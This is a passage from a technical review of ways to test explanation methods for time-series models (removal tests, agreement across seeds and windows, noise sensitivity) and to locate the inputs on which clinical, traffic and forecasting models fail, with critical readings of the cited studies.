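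Results on one synthetic dataset may not carry over to another. *TimeSliver* (2026) reports average scores for integrated gradients, not adjusted for chance, between 0.36 and 0.73 on four synthetic datasets. Analysts can build their own test data with *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that adds a pattern to a background signal and records the pattern's location.

A method can score low even when it correctly identifies what the model uses. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, argue that a model may need only part of the planted pattern and may also use information outside it. The raised level is a likely example, because the attributions seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changes, and a model might need only those points to recognise it. Shortening the pattern and checking whether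 the predictions change would show how much of it the model needs.

A high score shows only that the method can find the kind of pattern that was planted. In the spoken-digit test described earlier, a heatmap over time largely missed planted noise that frequency scores revealed. The planted pattern should therefore resemble the weakness the analyst suspects.

### Removing the highest-ranked parts

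The next check uses the real model and real data. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring readings, measures how far the predicted probability falls, and repeats this with readings chosen at random. If the probability falls as far with the random readings, the ranking is no better than chance.

Turbé and colleagues tested six methods on three kinds of network and three datasets. They measured the relative drop

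$$\tilde{S} = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}$$

where $S(X)$ is the model's probability for the class before the replacement and $S(\bar{X})$ is the probability after it. They plotted the drop against the share of readings replaced and took the area under the curve, so higher is better. They replaced readings with random noise, and to make this noise familiar to the networks, they had trained them on series in which noise covered up to 80% of the time steps. The table shows four of the rankings for heart traces.

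| Network | Random ranking | KernelShap | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.326 | 0.348 |
| Convolutional | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
| Transformer | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.581 | 0.619 |

KernelShap, which fits a local surrogate to estimate Shapley values, did worse than random in four of the nine combinations of network and dataset. Shapley sampling, which averages over random orders of the inputs, was best or joint best in eight. Since both methods estimate Shapley values, KernelShap probably did badly because its estimates were poor.

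Schlegel and Keim, in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, rated KernelShap much more highly. They replaced more and more readings until the predicted class changed. On one set of sensor recordings, replacing readings in KernelShap's order changed the class of 3,472 out of 3,636 series. But this often required replacing a great many readings, and by then a random ranking, which they did not test, might have done as well. As in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the outcome also depended on the replacement values, so Schlegel and Keim recommend trying several.

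Removing many readings at once can also hide their effects. Suppose one reading raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a correct ranking that puts these two first appears to fail. Jang and colleagues remove the readings one at a time and add up the size of each change. In simplified form, with $x_k$ for the input after $k$ removals, the score is

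$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl|F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\bigr|$$

which gives 0.6 in the example. The problem is a practical one. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, they removed the top 10% of readings at once, ranked by integrated gradients. This changed 2.6% of the predictions when they ranked readings by the size of the score and 14.5% when they kept the signs, so that readings pushing the same way went first. The attributions were the same in both cases.

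Passing a removal test shows that the ranking is better than chance, but the individual scores may still be wrong. Turbé and colleagues found that none of their six methods gave scores in proportion to the effect of removing the readings, so a reading with a tenth of the total score need not account for a tenth of the prediction. The removal test and the planted-signal test can also contradict each other. When Baer and colleagues ran both, the explanations recovered the planted pattern better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while scores on the removal test were better for the other class in six. For individual series, the correlation between the two tests' scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. An analyst should at least report the results for each class separately.

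The test also does not show that the model's evidence makes medical sense. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) reports that masking the hospital visits that its method ranked highest changed the model's predictions most, but notes that this does not establish a cause in the clinical sense.

### Agreement across training seeds

The seed is a number that determines the random weights a network starts training with. Models that differ only in their seed usually have about the same accuracy, so an analyst might expect their attributions to be similar too.

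In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested this on 873,710 heart traces from 192,257 patients at a Dutch university hospital, each reduced to one typical heartbeat in eight leads. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained the same convolutional network ten times with different seeds. The 90 models were accurate, with an average AUROC above 95 for every diagnosis. They then used 12 methods to explain the models' predictions for 1,351 traces from 250 other patients, which produced more than 1.5 million attribution maps.

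Two of the methods measure sensitivity. Saliency takes the size of the gradient, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the trace. Seven estimate contributions: gradient times input, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of these, GradientSHAP, DeepLift, DeepLiftSHAP and Shapley sampling. Of the other three, GradCAM uses the activity of a late layer in the network, guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation, and Guided GradCAM combines the two.

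The study consisted of four tests.

- **Different methods on the same model.** The two most similar methods, GradientSHAP and smoothed integrated gradients, had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between the families were low throughout. This is partly to be expected, since a gradient and a contribution measure different things.
- **The same method on models with different seeds.** The average correlation was only 0.52. (The averages for the nine diagnoses run from 0.54 to 0.62, so the overall figure may be slightly higher.) Most methods scored between 0.41 and 0.65, with Guided GradCAM lowest at 0.29 and SmoothGrad highest at 0.82. Even for a normal heart rhythm, which should involve only a few parts of the heartbeat, the average was 0.57.
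- **Random weights.** In one model for atrial fibrillation, Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the model learned should then lose all resemblance to the original. For most methods the correlation fell to about zero, but for Saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation some resemblance remained even when all the layers were random.
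- **Removal of highly ranked readings.** They replaced the top 30% of readings, 1% at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring readings plus a little noise. AUROC fell to about 50, the level of guessing, with SmoothGrad's ranking, and to about 65 with DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input and Saliency. With most other methods it fell to about 75, and with GradCAM only to 92. The study gives no result for random removal, so it is hard to say how good a fall to 75 is.

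SmoothGrad did best on the seed and removal tests, yet part of its map remained after everything the model had learned was erased. That part presumably comes from the shape of the trace or the structure of the network. Both are the same for every seed, so they would also raise the agreement between seeds. On the seed test alone, SmoothGrad would have seemed the most trustworthy of the 12 methods.

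#### Faulty methods or different models?

Arends and colleagues treat the low agreement between seeds as evidence against the attribution methods. They cite the principle that models with the same function should receive the same attributions, but they also suggest that different starting weights may lead to different and equally valid solutions. The second point seems to weaken the first.

Two equally accurate models can agree on nearly every real trace and still respond differently when part of a trace changes. Integrated gradients depend only on how a model's output responds to its input, so if two models have different integrated gradients for the same trace and reference, they must respond differently somewhere between that reference and the trace. The difference may occur only on scaled-down traces that no patient produces, in which case it matters little in use.

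*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions even if every attribution is faithful. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) goes further and treats low overlap between attributions as evidence that the models reach their predictions in different ways. This inference holds only if the attributions are reliable, and some are unstable even for a single model.

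*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of disagreement by changing either the model's seed or the seed for the explanation's random sampling, one at a time. The experiments used tables of personal and medical data rather than time series. The model's seed generally mattered more on small datasets, and the sampling seed mattered more on large ones. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, two explanations of the same prediction by the same neural network had a different top-ranked input in 43% of comparisons, so it is sensible to start by rerunning the explanation on an unchanged model. In the heart-trace study, sampling cannot account for all the disagreement, because methods such as Saliency and integrated gradients don't use random sampling.

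A removal test across models would give more direct evidence of whether two models rely on different parts of the trace. The analyst ranks the readings by model A's attributions, removes the top ones from the inputs of both A and B, and then repeats this with B's ranking. If each model loses more accuracy under its own ranking than under the other's, the models probably rely on different parts. If both rankings reduce both models' accuracy equally, the attribution maps may differ more than the models do. Arends and colleagues did not run this test, and the correlation of 0.52 they report is not enough to distinguish these cases. Their other tests give stronger evidence of faulty methods, especially GradCAM's poor result on removal.

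If the models do differ, a weakness found in one may disappear after retraining, and another may take its place. The analyst should examine the model that will be deployed and treat a finding as general only if it recurs across seeds. Averages over many attribution maps may be more reliable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that, for image models, statistics computed over many attributions were stable across seeds.

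High agreement between repeated explanations does not prove that they are faithful either. Hwang and colleagues made explanations more repeatable by replacing the background data with a few cluster centres. On the credit data, the resulting attributions were three to eight times as far from those computed with the full data as the attributions from random sampling were.

### Agreement between overlapping windows

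A monitoring model processes a new window every few minutes or hours, so the same reading appears in many windows. If the reading's importance relative to its neighbours changes completely from one window to the next, an analyst cannot tell which explanation to trust.

In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same series at three positions in a larger window filled with noise. They compared how three attribution methods ranked the readings, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across five datasets, the average $\tau$ for convolutional and transformer networks ranged from −0.11 to 0.48, so the rankings were often unrelated.

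The recurrent LSTM scored far higher, with averages from 0.48 to 0.95, but largely because its attributions were concentrated on the last time steps, whatever the series contained. Explanations can therefore agree because they are all wrong in the same way. On a power-demand dataset, one method reached an agreement of 0.94 while its top-ranked readings included at most 4% of the real signal.

A failure can also be harmless, since it may be correct for a model to give a peak more weight at the end of a window than in the middle, where the surrounding readings are different. Balestra and colleagues therefore compare only the order of importance among the readings that both windows share. If the order changes, the analyst can remove the readings whose rank changed from both windows and see whether the model's response changes too.

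### Sensitivity to small input changes

For the last check, the analyst adds a little noise to the input, of about the size that the sensor itself produces, and computes the explanation again. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define the drift of an explanation $E$ as its average change under such noise, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

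$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[d\bigl(E(x), E(x + \delta)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise and $d$ is the distance between two explanations. In tests on data that included Norwegian electricity demand and human movement, methods based on gradients and Shapley values were often unstable.

The two-sensor model from the first section shows what such a failure can mean. It returns the lower of two readings, and the reference is zero. With readings of 1.00 and 1.02, integrated gradients give the first sensor a contribution of 1.00 and the second nothing. If noise raises the first reading to 1.04, the second sensor gets 1.02 and the first nothing. The output rises by only 0.02, but all of the contribution moves from one sensor to the other. Using straight-line distance, integrated gradients score 0.41 for this change. Shapley values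 move only from 0.50 each to 0.51 each and score 0.99.

Because the score is low, the analyst should not conclude from a single input that the model ignores the second sensor, though integrated gradients may still be faithful. The analyst should also check whether a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the prediction. If it does, the explanation ought to change too, and the analyst has found a weakness in the model.

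A method can get a perfect ERI of 1 without explaining anything. For example, one that returned the same map for every patient would have no drift. Sengupta and colleagues present the ERI as a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

### Abrupt explanations in intensive care

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, examined a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. Each week-long record contains 231 measurements at 2,016 time steps. They applied 14 explanation methods to two patients and judged the resulting heatmaps by eye.

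Gradient and SHAP methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLift, gave most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to the preceding hours. The maps also changed markedly between two predictions five minutes apart, although both patients were already in circulatory failure. These methods explain each prediction separately, without connecting one map to the next. Deleting or shuffling one reading at a time produced maps that looked like random noise, probably because a single reading has little effect in a record of 465,696.

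Methods designed for time series had other problems. FIT measures how much a reading shifts the model's predicted probabilities at each time step, and its importance scores changed abruptly. Yadav and Subbian suggest that it is too sensitive to brief shifts because it treats each step in isolation. Temporal integrated gradients put most of the importance on one or two measurements, at nearly the same level throughout the stay, so they gave little indication of what had triggered the failure. RETAIN, which uses a network's own attention weights, was designed for separate hospital visits rather than continuous monitoring. It produced smoother maps, but high scores tended to appear only after the failure had begun.

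Some heatmaps from deletion and shuffling methods assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. The model had no access to those readings, so the scores must come from an error in the method or in how it was applied. This conclusion does not depend on anyone's view of what a good heatmap looks like.

Yadav and Subbian propose learned masks instead. A mask $m$ gives each reading a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it to keep. In outline, a method such as DynaMask searches for the mask that minimises

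$$\text{change in prediction} + \lambda_1 \sum_{t,d} m_{t,d} + \lambda_2 \sum_{t,d} \bigl|m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}\bigr|$$

The second term favours keeping few readings, and the third penalises sudden changes over time. DynaMask replaces the readings it does not keep with blurred or averaged values, while the related ExtremalMask learns the replacement values. For both patients, the resulting maps were smoother and their scores rose as the failure approached.

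This is less impressive than it looks, because a larger $\lambda_2$ makes the map smoother whatever the model does. Yadav and Subbian did not test whether removing the highlighted readings changed the predictions. Jang and colleagues ran that test on a different task, predicting deaths in intensive care. When they removed readings one at a time, ExtremalMask scored lower than plain integrated gradients (0.204 compared with 0.342). When they removed the top 10% of readings together, ExtremalMask did better than integrated gradients ranked by size, changing 7.0% of predictions compared with 2.6%. The case for masks therefore depends partly on the test used, and two smooth heatmaps are not enough evidence to settle it.

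*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It replaces scores for single readings with a shared dictionary of clinical patterns, learned from the model's internal activity. Each pattern involves a few measurements, and its activity rises and falls over time in a smooth bell shape. These patterns may be much easier to read, but the smooth shape comes from the explanation method and is not evidence about the model.

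### Why a plausible heatmap is not enough

Although a patient's condition usually changes gradually, a model may react to a single faulty reading or to the moment when a nurse orders a test. A faithful heatmap would then look wrong to a doctor, who expects gradual change, but smoothing it would hide the weakness that the analyst is looking for.

*GARLIC* (2026), which presents a model for intensive-care data, relies on a plausible interpretation where a test is needed. Its heatmaps highlighted some stable readings in patients without sepsis, and the paper concedes that it is unclear why the model favoured these over similar readings. It still calls the attributions reasonable and clinically meaningful, on the grounds that stable readings are a sign of health. It also proposes smoothing the attribution scores and adjusting them to fit clinical knowledge. If the model relied on a shortcut that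 doctors would not expect, these changes could remove the evidence of it.

Rejecting a model because its heatmap looks odd can be just as mistaken. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two physicians GradCAM heatmaps from a model that predicts sex from heart traces. The physicians found no feature that the maps highlighted consistently, and their confidence in the model fell. They suspected that the model reacted to noise, or that it had learned what is typical of men and labelled everyone else a woman. Both ideas are worth testing, but Storås and colleagues thought the explanation method was more likely to be at fault. GradCAM's weak result in the removal test of the later heart-trace study makes this more credible.

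Expert judgement is most useful after the other checks. Turbé and colleagues found that Shapley sampling was the best of the methods they compared before using it to examine a model that detects a block in one of the heart's electrical pathways. The map highlighted a feature that cardiologists also use, so it was plausible. It also showed that the model relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors have criteria that use other leads. An engineer could follow this up by adding noise to that lead and measuring how many diagnoses the model misses.

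People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a convincing heatmap from a model's supplier is no substitute for independent tests.

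## Finding the inputs on which a model fails

An attribution explains one prediction at a time, but a hospital model may make thousands a day. To find where such a model fails, an analyst can start from its errors and look for a short description of the inputs where they occur. This description, called a risk region, might be "patients who barely move and whose kidney function is getting worse". Staff then know when to distrust the model, and the analyst knows which predictions to explain first.

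### From errors to rules

The analyst first reduces every series to a list of temporal properties and adds fixed facts such as a patient's age. The analyst then runs the model on data kept out of its training and records the error of each prediction. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that training data is unsuitable because deep networks often fit it almost perfectly, so the few errors there reveal little about new cases.

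The analyst then fits a shallow decision tree that predicts the recorded error from the properties. A tree divides the cases in two by comparing one property with a threshold, then divides each part again. At each split, the fitting procedure picks the property $j$ and threshold $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i:\,p_{ij}\le c}(e_i-\bar e_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{i:\,p_{ij}>c}(e_i-\bar e_{\text{high}})^2$$

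where $e_i$ is the error on case $i$, $p_{ij}$ is that case's value of property $j$, and $\bar e_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar e_{\text{high}}$ are the average errors on the two sides. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it is wrong on 10% of the 800 calmest series and on 60% of the 200 most volatile ones, a split between them lowers the sum from 160 to 120.

The groups at the ends of the tree are its leaves, and the comparisons that lead to a leaf make up its rule. A doctor can read and question a rule with four or five comparisons but would struggle with one that has twenty, so the tree has to stay shallow. Finally, the analyst applies the rules unchanged to new data and checks whether the error is still high.

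### Choosing the temporal properties

Liu and colleagues use 16 properties for each series and one more for the relationships between series.

| Family | Properties |
|---|---|
| Global characteristics | Average, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, slope divided by standard deviation, smoothed trend, dominant frequency, signal-to-noise ratio |
| Local dynamics | Short-term variability, high-frequency energy, jitter index, relative strength index, a test for stationarity, number of outlying readings |
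| Structural changes | Number of abrupt changes, variability of the trend between them |
| Relationships between series | How much the joint movement of the series varies over time |

The local properties capture differences that averages miss. One is short-term variability, the standard deviation of the changes from one reading to the next. A heart rate that stays at 80 and one that alternates between 60 and 100 have the same average, but the short-term variability is zero for the first and large for the second. Another is the relative strength index, which comes from finance and compares the total rise with the total fall. It is 50 when the two are equal and below 50 when the total fall is larger.

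Any such list may omit the property that matters. The traffic forecaster that failed on Saturdays is an example, since none of these 17 properties contains the day of the week. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how well a list predicts the model's errors:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(\tilde X)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E\Bigl[L\bigl(g(\tilde X),\ \ell(f(X),Y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the list of properties and fixed facts, $\ell(f(X),Y)$ is the error of the model $f$, and $g$ is a second model, chosen from a class $\mathcal G$ to predict this error. $L$ penalises the difference between the predicted and the actual error, so a lower score is better, despite the name "sufficiency measure".

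For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the score was 0.202 with the ten most important properties, 0.182 with 20, 0.176 with 30 and 0.166 with all of them. The model was wrong about 22.4% of test patients, so predicting a 22.4% chance of error for every one of them would score 0.224 × 0.776 = 0.174. The paper doesn't state which patients the scores refer to, but if the error rate among them was similar, using all the properties is only slightly better than this constant guess. The properties may still identify a few extreme groups, but they probably explain little about most individual errors.

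### Safe and risk regions in intensive care

The paper's first case study uses the same mortality model. Liu and colleagues used records with 53 hourly series, such as blood pressure and lab values, and nine fixed facts about each patient. They trained a transformer on 18,490 patients to predict death from 24 hours of data, then fitted the tree to the transformer's errors on other time segments from the same patients. Those segments are only partly held out, because the model may do better on patients it was trained on. They then tested the rules properly on 4,610 new patients.

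The paper gives the error rates and the sizes of the two regions. The other figures in the table follow from these.

| Group | Patients | Error rate | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe region | 241 | 3.7% | 9 |
| Risk region | 296 | 52.0% | 154 |
| Neither | 4,073 | 21% | 870 |
| All test patients | 4,610 | 22.4% | 1,033 |

The model does fail more often in the risk region. With 296 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate there runs from about 46% to 58%, far above the average. However, only about 15% of the wrong predictions fall in this region, and 84% concern patients in neither region. If a hospital stopped using the model for patients in the risk region, the error rate for everyone else would still be about 20%. The safe region covers only one patient in 19. A reader who saw only the error rates might well assume that the two regions together cover all the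 patients.

The safe region's rules require, among other things, high scores for mobility and for the ability to move without rubbing the skin, both from a scale nurses use to assess the risk of pressure sores. Patients who meet these rules are likely to survive, so the model may be right about them simply because it predicts survival. Liu and colleagues don't report how many patients died in each region. If nine of the 241 patients in the safe region died and the model predicted that all would live, its error rate would be 3.7% even though it missed every death. Before trusting the model there, a hospital would need to know both how many deaths it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

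The rules for the risk region describe sicker patients. One requires a relative strength index of at most 44.64 for the motor part of a coma scale, meaning that the score's rises added up to at most about 81% of its falls. A rule for the safe region can't be interpreted as written. It requires the short-term variability of the activity score, measured as a standard deviation, to be above −0.01. A standard deviation can't be negative, so either Liu and colleagues rescaled the values or this condition excludes nobody. Anyone who wants to use such rules on a ward would first need to convert the thresholds back into clinical units.

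### Many candidate rules and small leaves

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran the region analysis without temporal properties. They found a safe region of 215 patients with an error rate of 8.8% and a risk region of only 30 patients with an error rate of 36.7%. They present this result as clearly inferior, and the small size of the risk region supports that. But 11 errors among 30 patients are compatible with a true error rate between about 22% and 55%, so the risk region's error rate may be no higher than average.

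Small groups are especially treacherous when there are many to choose from. With 16 properties for each of 53 series, the tree has 848 properties available, before counting age and the rest. *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for weaknesses in image models, gives a formula for how quickly the possible subgroups multiply. If each property is either low or high, there are

$$\binom{848}{2}\times 2^2\approx 1.4\ \text{million}$$

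rules that combine two of them. A tree doesn't try them all, but it does pick out extremes. If the true error rate is 22.4% everywhere, a random group of 30 patients will still contain 11 or more errors about 5% of the time, so among 100 such groups an analyst can expect five false alarms.

The analyst should therefore set a minimum leaf size, perhaps a few hundred cases for error rates like these, and choose a handful of rules before looking at the new data. Testing hundreds of rules on the new data would repeat the problem.

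The analyst can check the threshold too. *GH-ESD* (2025), also about image models, argues that hard boundaries between subgroups are sensitive to noise, and instead tests whether the error rises steadily as a case fits the suspected description more closely. For the mortality model, the analyst could plot the error rate against the lowest mobility score. The rule is more credible if the error rises gradually as mobility falls than if it is high only in a narrow band just below the threshold of 0.58. Some real failures do start abruptly, for example when a sensor reaches its maximum, so a sudden jump is a reason to re-examine the rule but does not disprove it.

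### Warning signs in the attributions

Methods that search for risk regions use attributions only after the search, if at all. In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) look for signs of failure in the attributions themselves. Their tool, AIChronoLens, examines models that forecast mobile network traffic so that operators can plan capacity. It addresses a problem they found when they grouped one model's attributions by shape. Very different traffic curves could have nearly the same attribution, so the scores alone did not show what the model was reacting to.

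The tool works as follows.

1. It computes an attribution for each of the $n$ readings in the input window, using Shapley values or a method that traces the output back through the network's weights.
2. It rescales the readings to lie between −1 and 1 and compares every pair of them with the formula

$$G_{ij}=\tilde x_i\tilde x_j-\sqrt{1-\tilde x_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-\tilde x_j^2}$$

3. It correlates each row of this table with the attribution scores, which gives one correlation for each reading.
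4. It repeats this for every forecast and places the resulting columns side by side.

For example, a window might have a low, a middle and a high reading, rescaled to −1, 0 and 1, with attributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The row for the high reading is (−1, 0, 1), and its correlation with the attributions is 0.94. The row for the low reading is (1, 0, −1), and its correlation is −0.94. The row for the highest reading in a window is always the rescaled series, so a positive correlation for that row means that higher readings tended to receive higher attributions.

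As the window slides forward, each reading moves back one place. If the model responds to that reading consistently, the columns form clean triangles of positive or negative correlation. Ragged or broken triangles show that the response has changed.

#### Results on two networks

The first dataset covers three months of traffic in a large European city, recorded every three minutes. A recurrent network forecast the next value from the previous 20, with a mean absolute error of 0.67 gigabytes per minute. Its errors were larger where the triangles were ragged, mostly when traffic fell abruptly and the model misjudged where the fall would stop. This happened at traffic volumes that were rare in the training data. Fernández Pérez and colleagues copied three days of training data, deleted readings to create more abrupt falls, and trained a new model. Its error was about a third lower around such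 falls (0.619, down from 0.921) but slightly higher over the whole test set (0.69, up from 0.67).

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for the tool is weaker. The new model also had an extra activation function before its output, so the added data may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers found the pattern and measured the improvement on the same test set. They also plotted the errors against the change in traffic, which shows the same weakness without any attributions. The score for ragged triangles uses three later forecasts, or nine minutes of further data, so it can't warn an operator in time.

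A sharp difference between two successive columns is a simpler signal, and it is available sooner. The second dataset records the number of active users at a mobile base station in Madrid every six minutes. When successive columns differed sharply, the forecast switched between too high and too low in 65% of cases, with a mean absolute error of 0.46, compared with 0.13 overall. Fernández Pérez and colleagues attribute these errors to data that is inherently hard to predict. Running other forecasting models on the same moments would test that.

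They also trained a second network to predict the forecaster's error from these patterns, and added the predicted error to the forecast. In the city, this lowered the mean squared error of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, from 0.226 to 0.098, and that of PatchTST, a transformer, from 0.109 to 0.074. In Madrid, DLinear improved only from 0.210 to 0.197, and PatchTST got worse, from 0.284 to 0.321. They compared the patterns with plain Shapley values as inputs for the second network, but not with the traffic readings, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

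### Four kinds of model on four kinds of data

A model can also fail on a whole type of data. *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2025) compared a classical statistical model (ARIMA), gradient boosting (many small decision trees added together), the pretrained forecaster Chronos and the general language model Llama. It tested Llama both as released and after further training. The data were six series of daily share prices, one building's electricity use by the minute, 66 series of hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne, and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts, in which 76% of the values are zero.

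The table shows the mean absolute scaled error, where lower is better. This is a model's average error divided by the average error of a simple forecast on the training data. The simple forecast repeats the value from one season earlier.

| Data | ARIMA | Gradient boosting | Chronos | Llama | Llama, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 7.69 | 4.32 | 5.48 | 88.06 | 8.92 |
| Electricity | 2.89 | 0.84 | 2.33 | 40.06 | 14.07 |
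| Pedestrians | 1.86 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 3.21 | 1.77 |
| Car parts | 1.38 | 0.77 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Gradient boosting had the lowest error throughout, and Widener and colleagues conclude that foundation models (large models pretrained on many datasets) excel only on stable data or data with a clear trend. This conclusion is too strong, because the gap between gradient boosting and Chronos on share prices is based on only six shares with widely scattered errors, and Chronos was more accurate in percentage terms (5.3% error compared with 10.3%). The infinite error values for car parts are also suspicious, because the divisor depends only on the training data and should be the same for every model. The difference between models probably comes from how the study handled parts whose sales never changed.

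The pedestrian result has a simpler explanation. Chronos lacked information, much like the traffic forecaster on Saturdays. It received only the last 72 hours, while gradient boosting could use the count from exactly one week before, which was one of its two most important inputs by Shapley value. However, Chronos also had an advantage, because its developers had already used the pedestrian and car-parts data.

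#### What the explanations add

The explanations for gradient boosting are informative. They highlight the weekly pedestrian count, and they show that the most important input for car parts was whether the previous month's sales were zero, which suits such sparse data.

Chronos has no such named inputs, so Widener and colleagues trained a surrogate model on its forecasts and explained the surrogate instead. The surrogate relied on recent values for share prices, but mostly on running averages and measures of spread for the other data. They infer that Chronos falls back on averages when patterns get complicated. But the surrogate's error is close to that of Chronos only for share prices (5.60 compared with 5.48). Its error is about half that of Chronos on the electricity data (1.29 compared with 2.33) and the pedestrian data (0.71 compared with 1.47), so it doesn't imitate Chronos closely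 enough to explain why Chronos fails on them.

They also applied a version of LIME directly to Chronos. Cutting the share prices into 10 segments instead of 20 changed which parts looked important. When they replaced segments with zeros, most explanations for the car parts data were blank because most of the values were already zero.

#### Two ratings of unequal errors

Widener and colleagues use two ratings to check whether a model is equally reliable for all series and at all times of year. Lower is better for both. The average treatment effect measures how much the error depends on which series the model is forecasting:

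$$\mathrm{ATE}=\bigl|\,\mathbb E[O\mid do(T=i)]-\mathbb E[O\mid do(T=0)]\,\bigr|$$

where $O$ is the error and $T$ is the series. The notation $do(T=i)$ means switching to series $i$ while keeping the mix of months or weekdays the same. The weighted rejection score measures whether errors differ between months or weekdays. It compares every pair of groups with a t-test and adds up the significant differences:

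$$\mathrm{WRS}=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

$x_i$ is the number of significant differences at confidence level $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the 95%, 75% and 60% levels. These were the results for share prices.

| Model | Scaled error | Average treatment effect | Weighted rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 4.32 | 28.76 | 0.85 |
| Chronos | 5.48 | 13.64 | 0.66 |
| ARIMA | 7.69 | 18.19 | 0.75 |
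| Llama, further trained | 8.92 | 20.20 | 0.85 |
| Llama | 88.06 | 106.02 | 0.27 |

Gradient boosting had the worst rejection score, or tied for it, on all three datasets that received ratings, so it is worth checking whether its errors vary by month or weekday despite its good average. But Llama, by far the least accurate model, has the best rejection score, probably because the t-test measures the gap between groups relative to the spread of the errors. Suppose one model's average error is 1.0 on weekdays and 1.5 at weekends, with a standard deviation of 1, and another's is 10 and 12, with a standard deviation of 20. With 100 forecasts in each group, the t-values are about 3.5 and 0.7. The first model fails at all three levels and the second passes at all three, although its weekend gap is four times as large. An analyst should therefore report the size of the gap as well. The 60% level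 is also very lax, since 40% of comparisons fail it by chance when there is no difference.

The average treatment effect has the opposite problem. It is measured in the units of the data, so it tends to grow with the size of the errors, and a busy pedestrian sensor can raise it just because it counts more pedestrians.

### Do newer forecasters change the result?

For electricity, foundation models mostly forecast better than models trained for the task. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models on 54 energy datasets without training them on any of the data. The median error, scaled to make datasets comparable, was 0.472 for Chronos-2 and 0.474 for TiRex-2, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost, a gradient boosting method that they tuned and trained on the full history of each dataset. Forecasts were more accurate for aggregated data such as national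 demand, so a single building recorded by the minute, as in the older comparison, may still be difficult. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports a similar lead of 11.8 percentage points of skill over the best model trained for the task, on 100 tasks from many fields. However, Obermeier and colleagues point out that the tree models in that benchmark ran without extra inputs such as weather or holidays.

How well time series foundation models forecast pedestrian counts depends on the available history. In *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?*, Hari, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM excelled on Melbourne sensors when given very long windows of 8,192 and 16,000 hours. A five-day festival in Amsterdam had no such history. For 24-hour forecasts on the last day at a busy sensor, repeating the previous day beat every other model by at least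 20 people per three-minute reading. None of the seven models predicted a late surge of visitors around the fireworks one evening. The event programme would have helped, but the models used only past counts.

The car-parts result remains unresolved. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) notes that the benchmarks used to rank foundation models contain very little sparse demand for spare parts, so success on them is little evidence of how the models perform on car parts.

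Foundation models also do poorly on certain inputs. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) analysed 1,728 forecasts and found that foundation models continue a trend less strongly than classical models do. It recommends classical models when the trend is strong and clear. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulated series grew and then levelled off near 200, but three foundation models forecast a decline. By the 48th step, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Their scaled errors were between 5.30 and 12.22, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last season. Faulty inputs can also cause failures. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, forecasters that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust to faulty data, with a rank correlation of −0.54.

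### From a rule to a cause

"Series that have levelled off" is a good rule for the simulated failure, but *Foundation or Formula?* could not establish what in the models causes the decline. A rule describes where errors are common, and those errors could have several causes.

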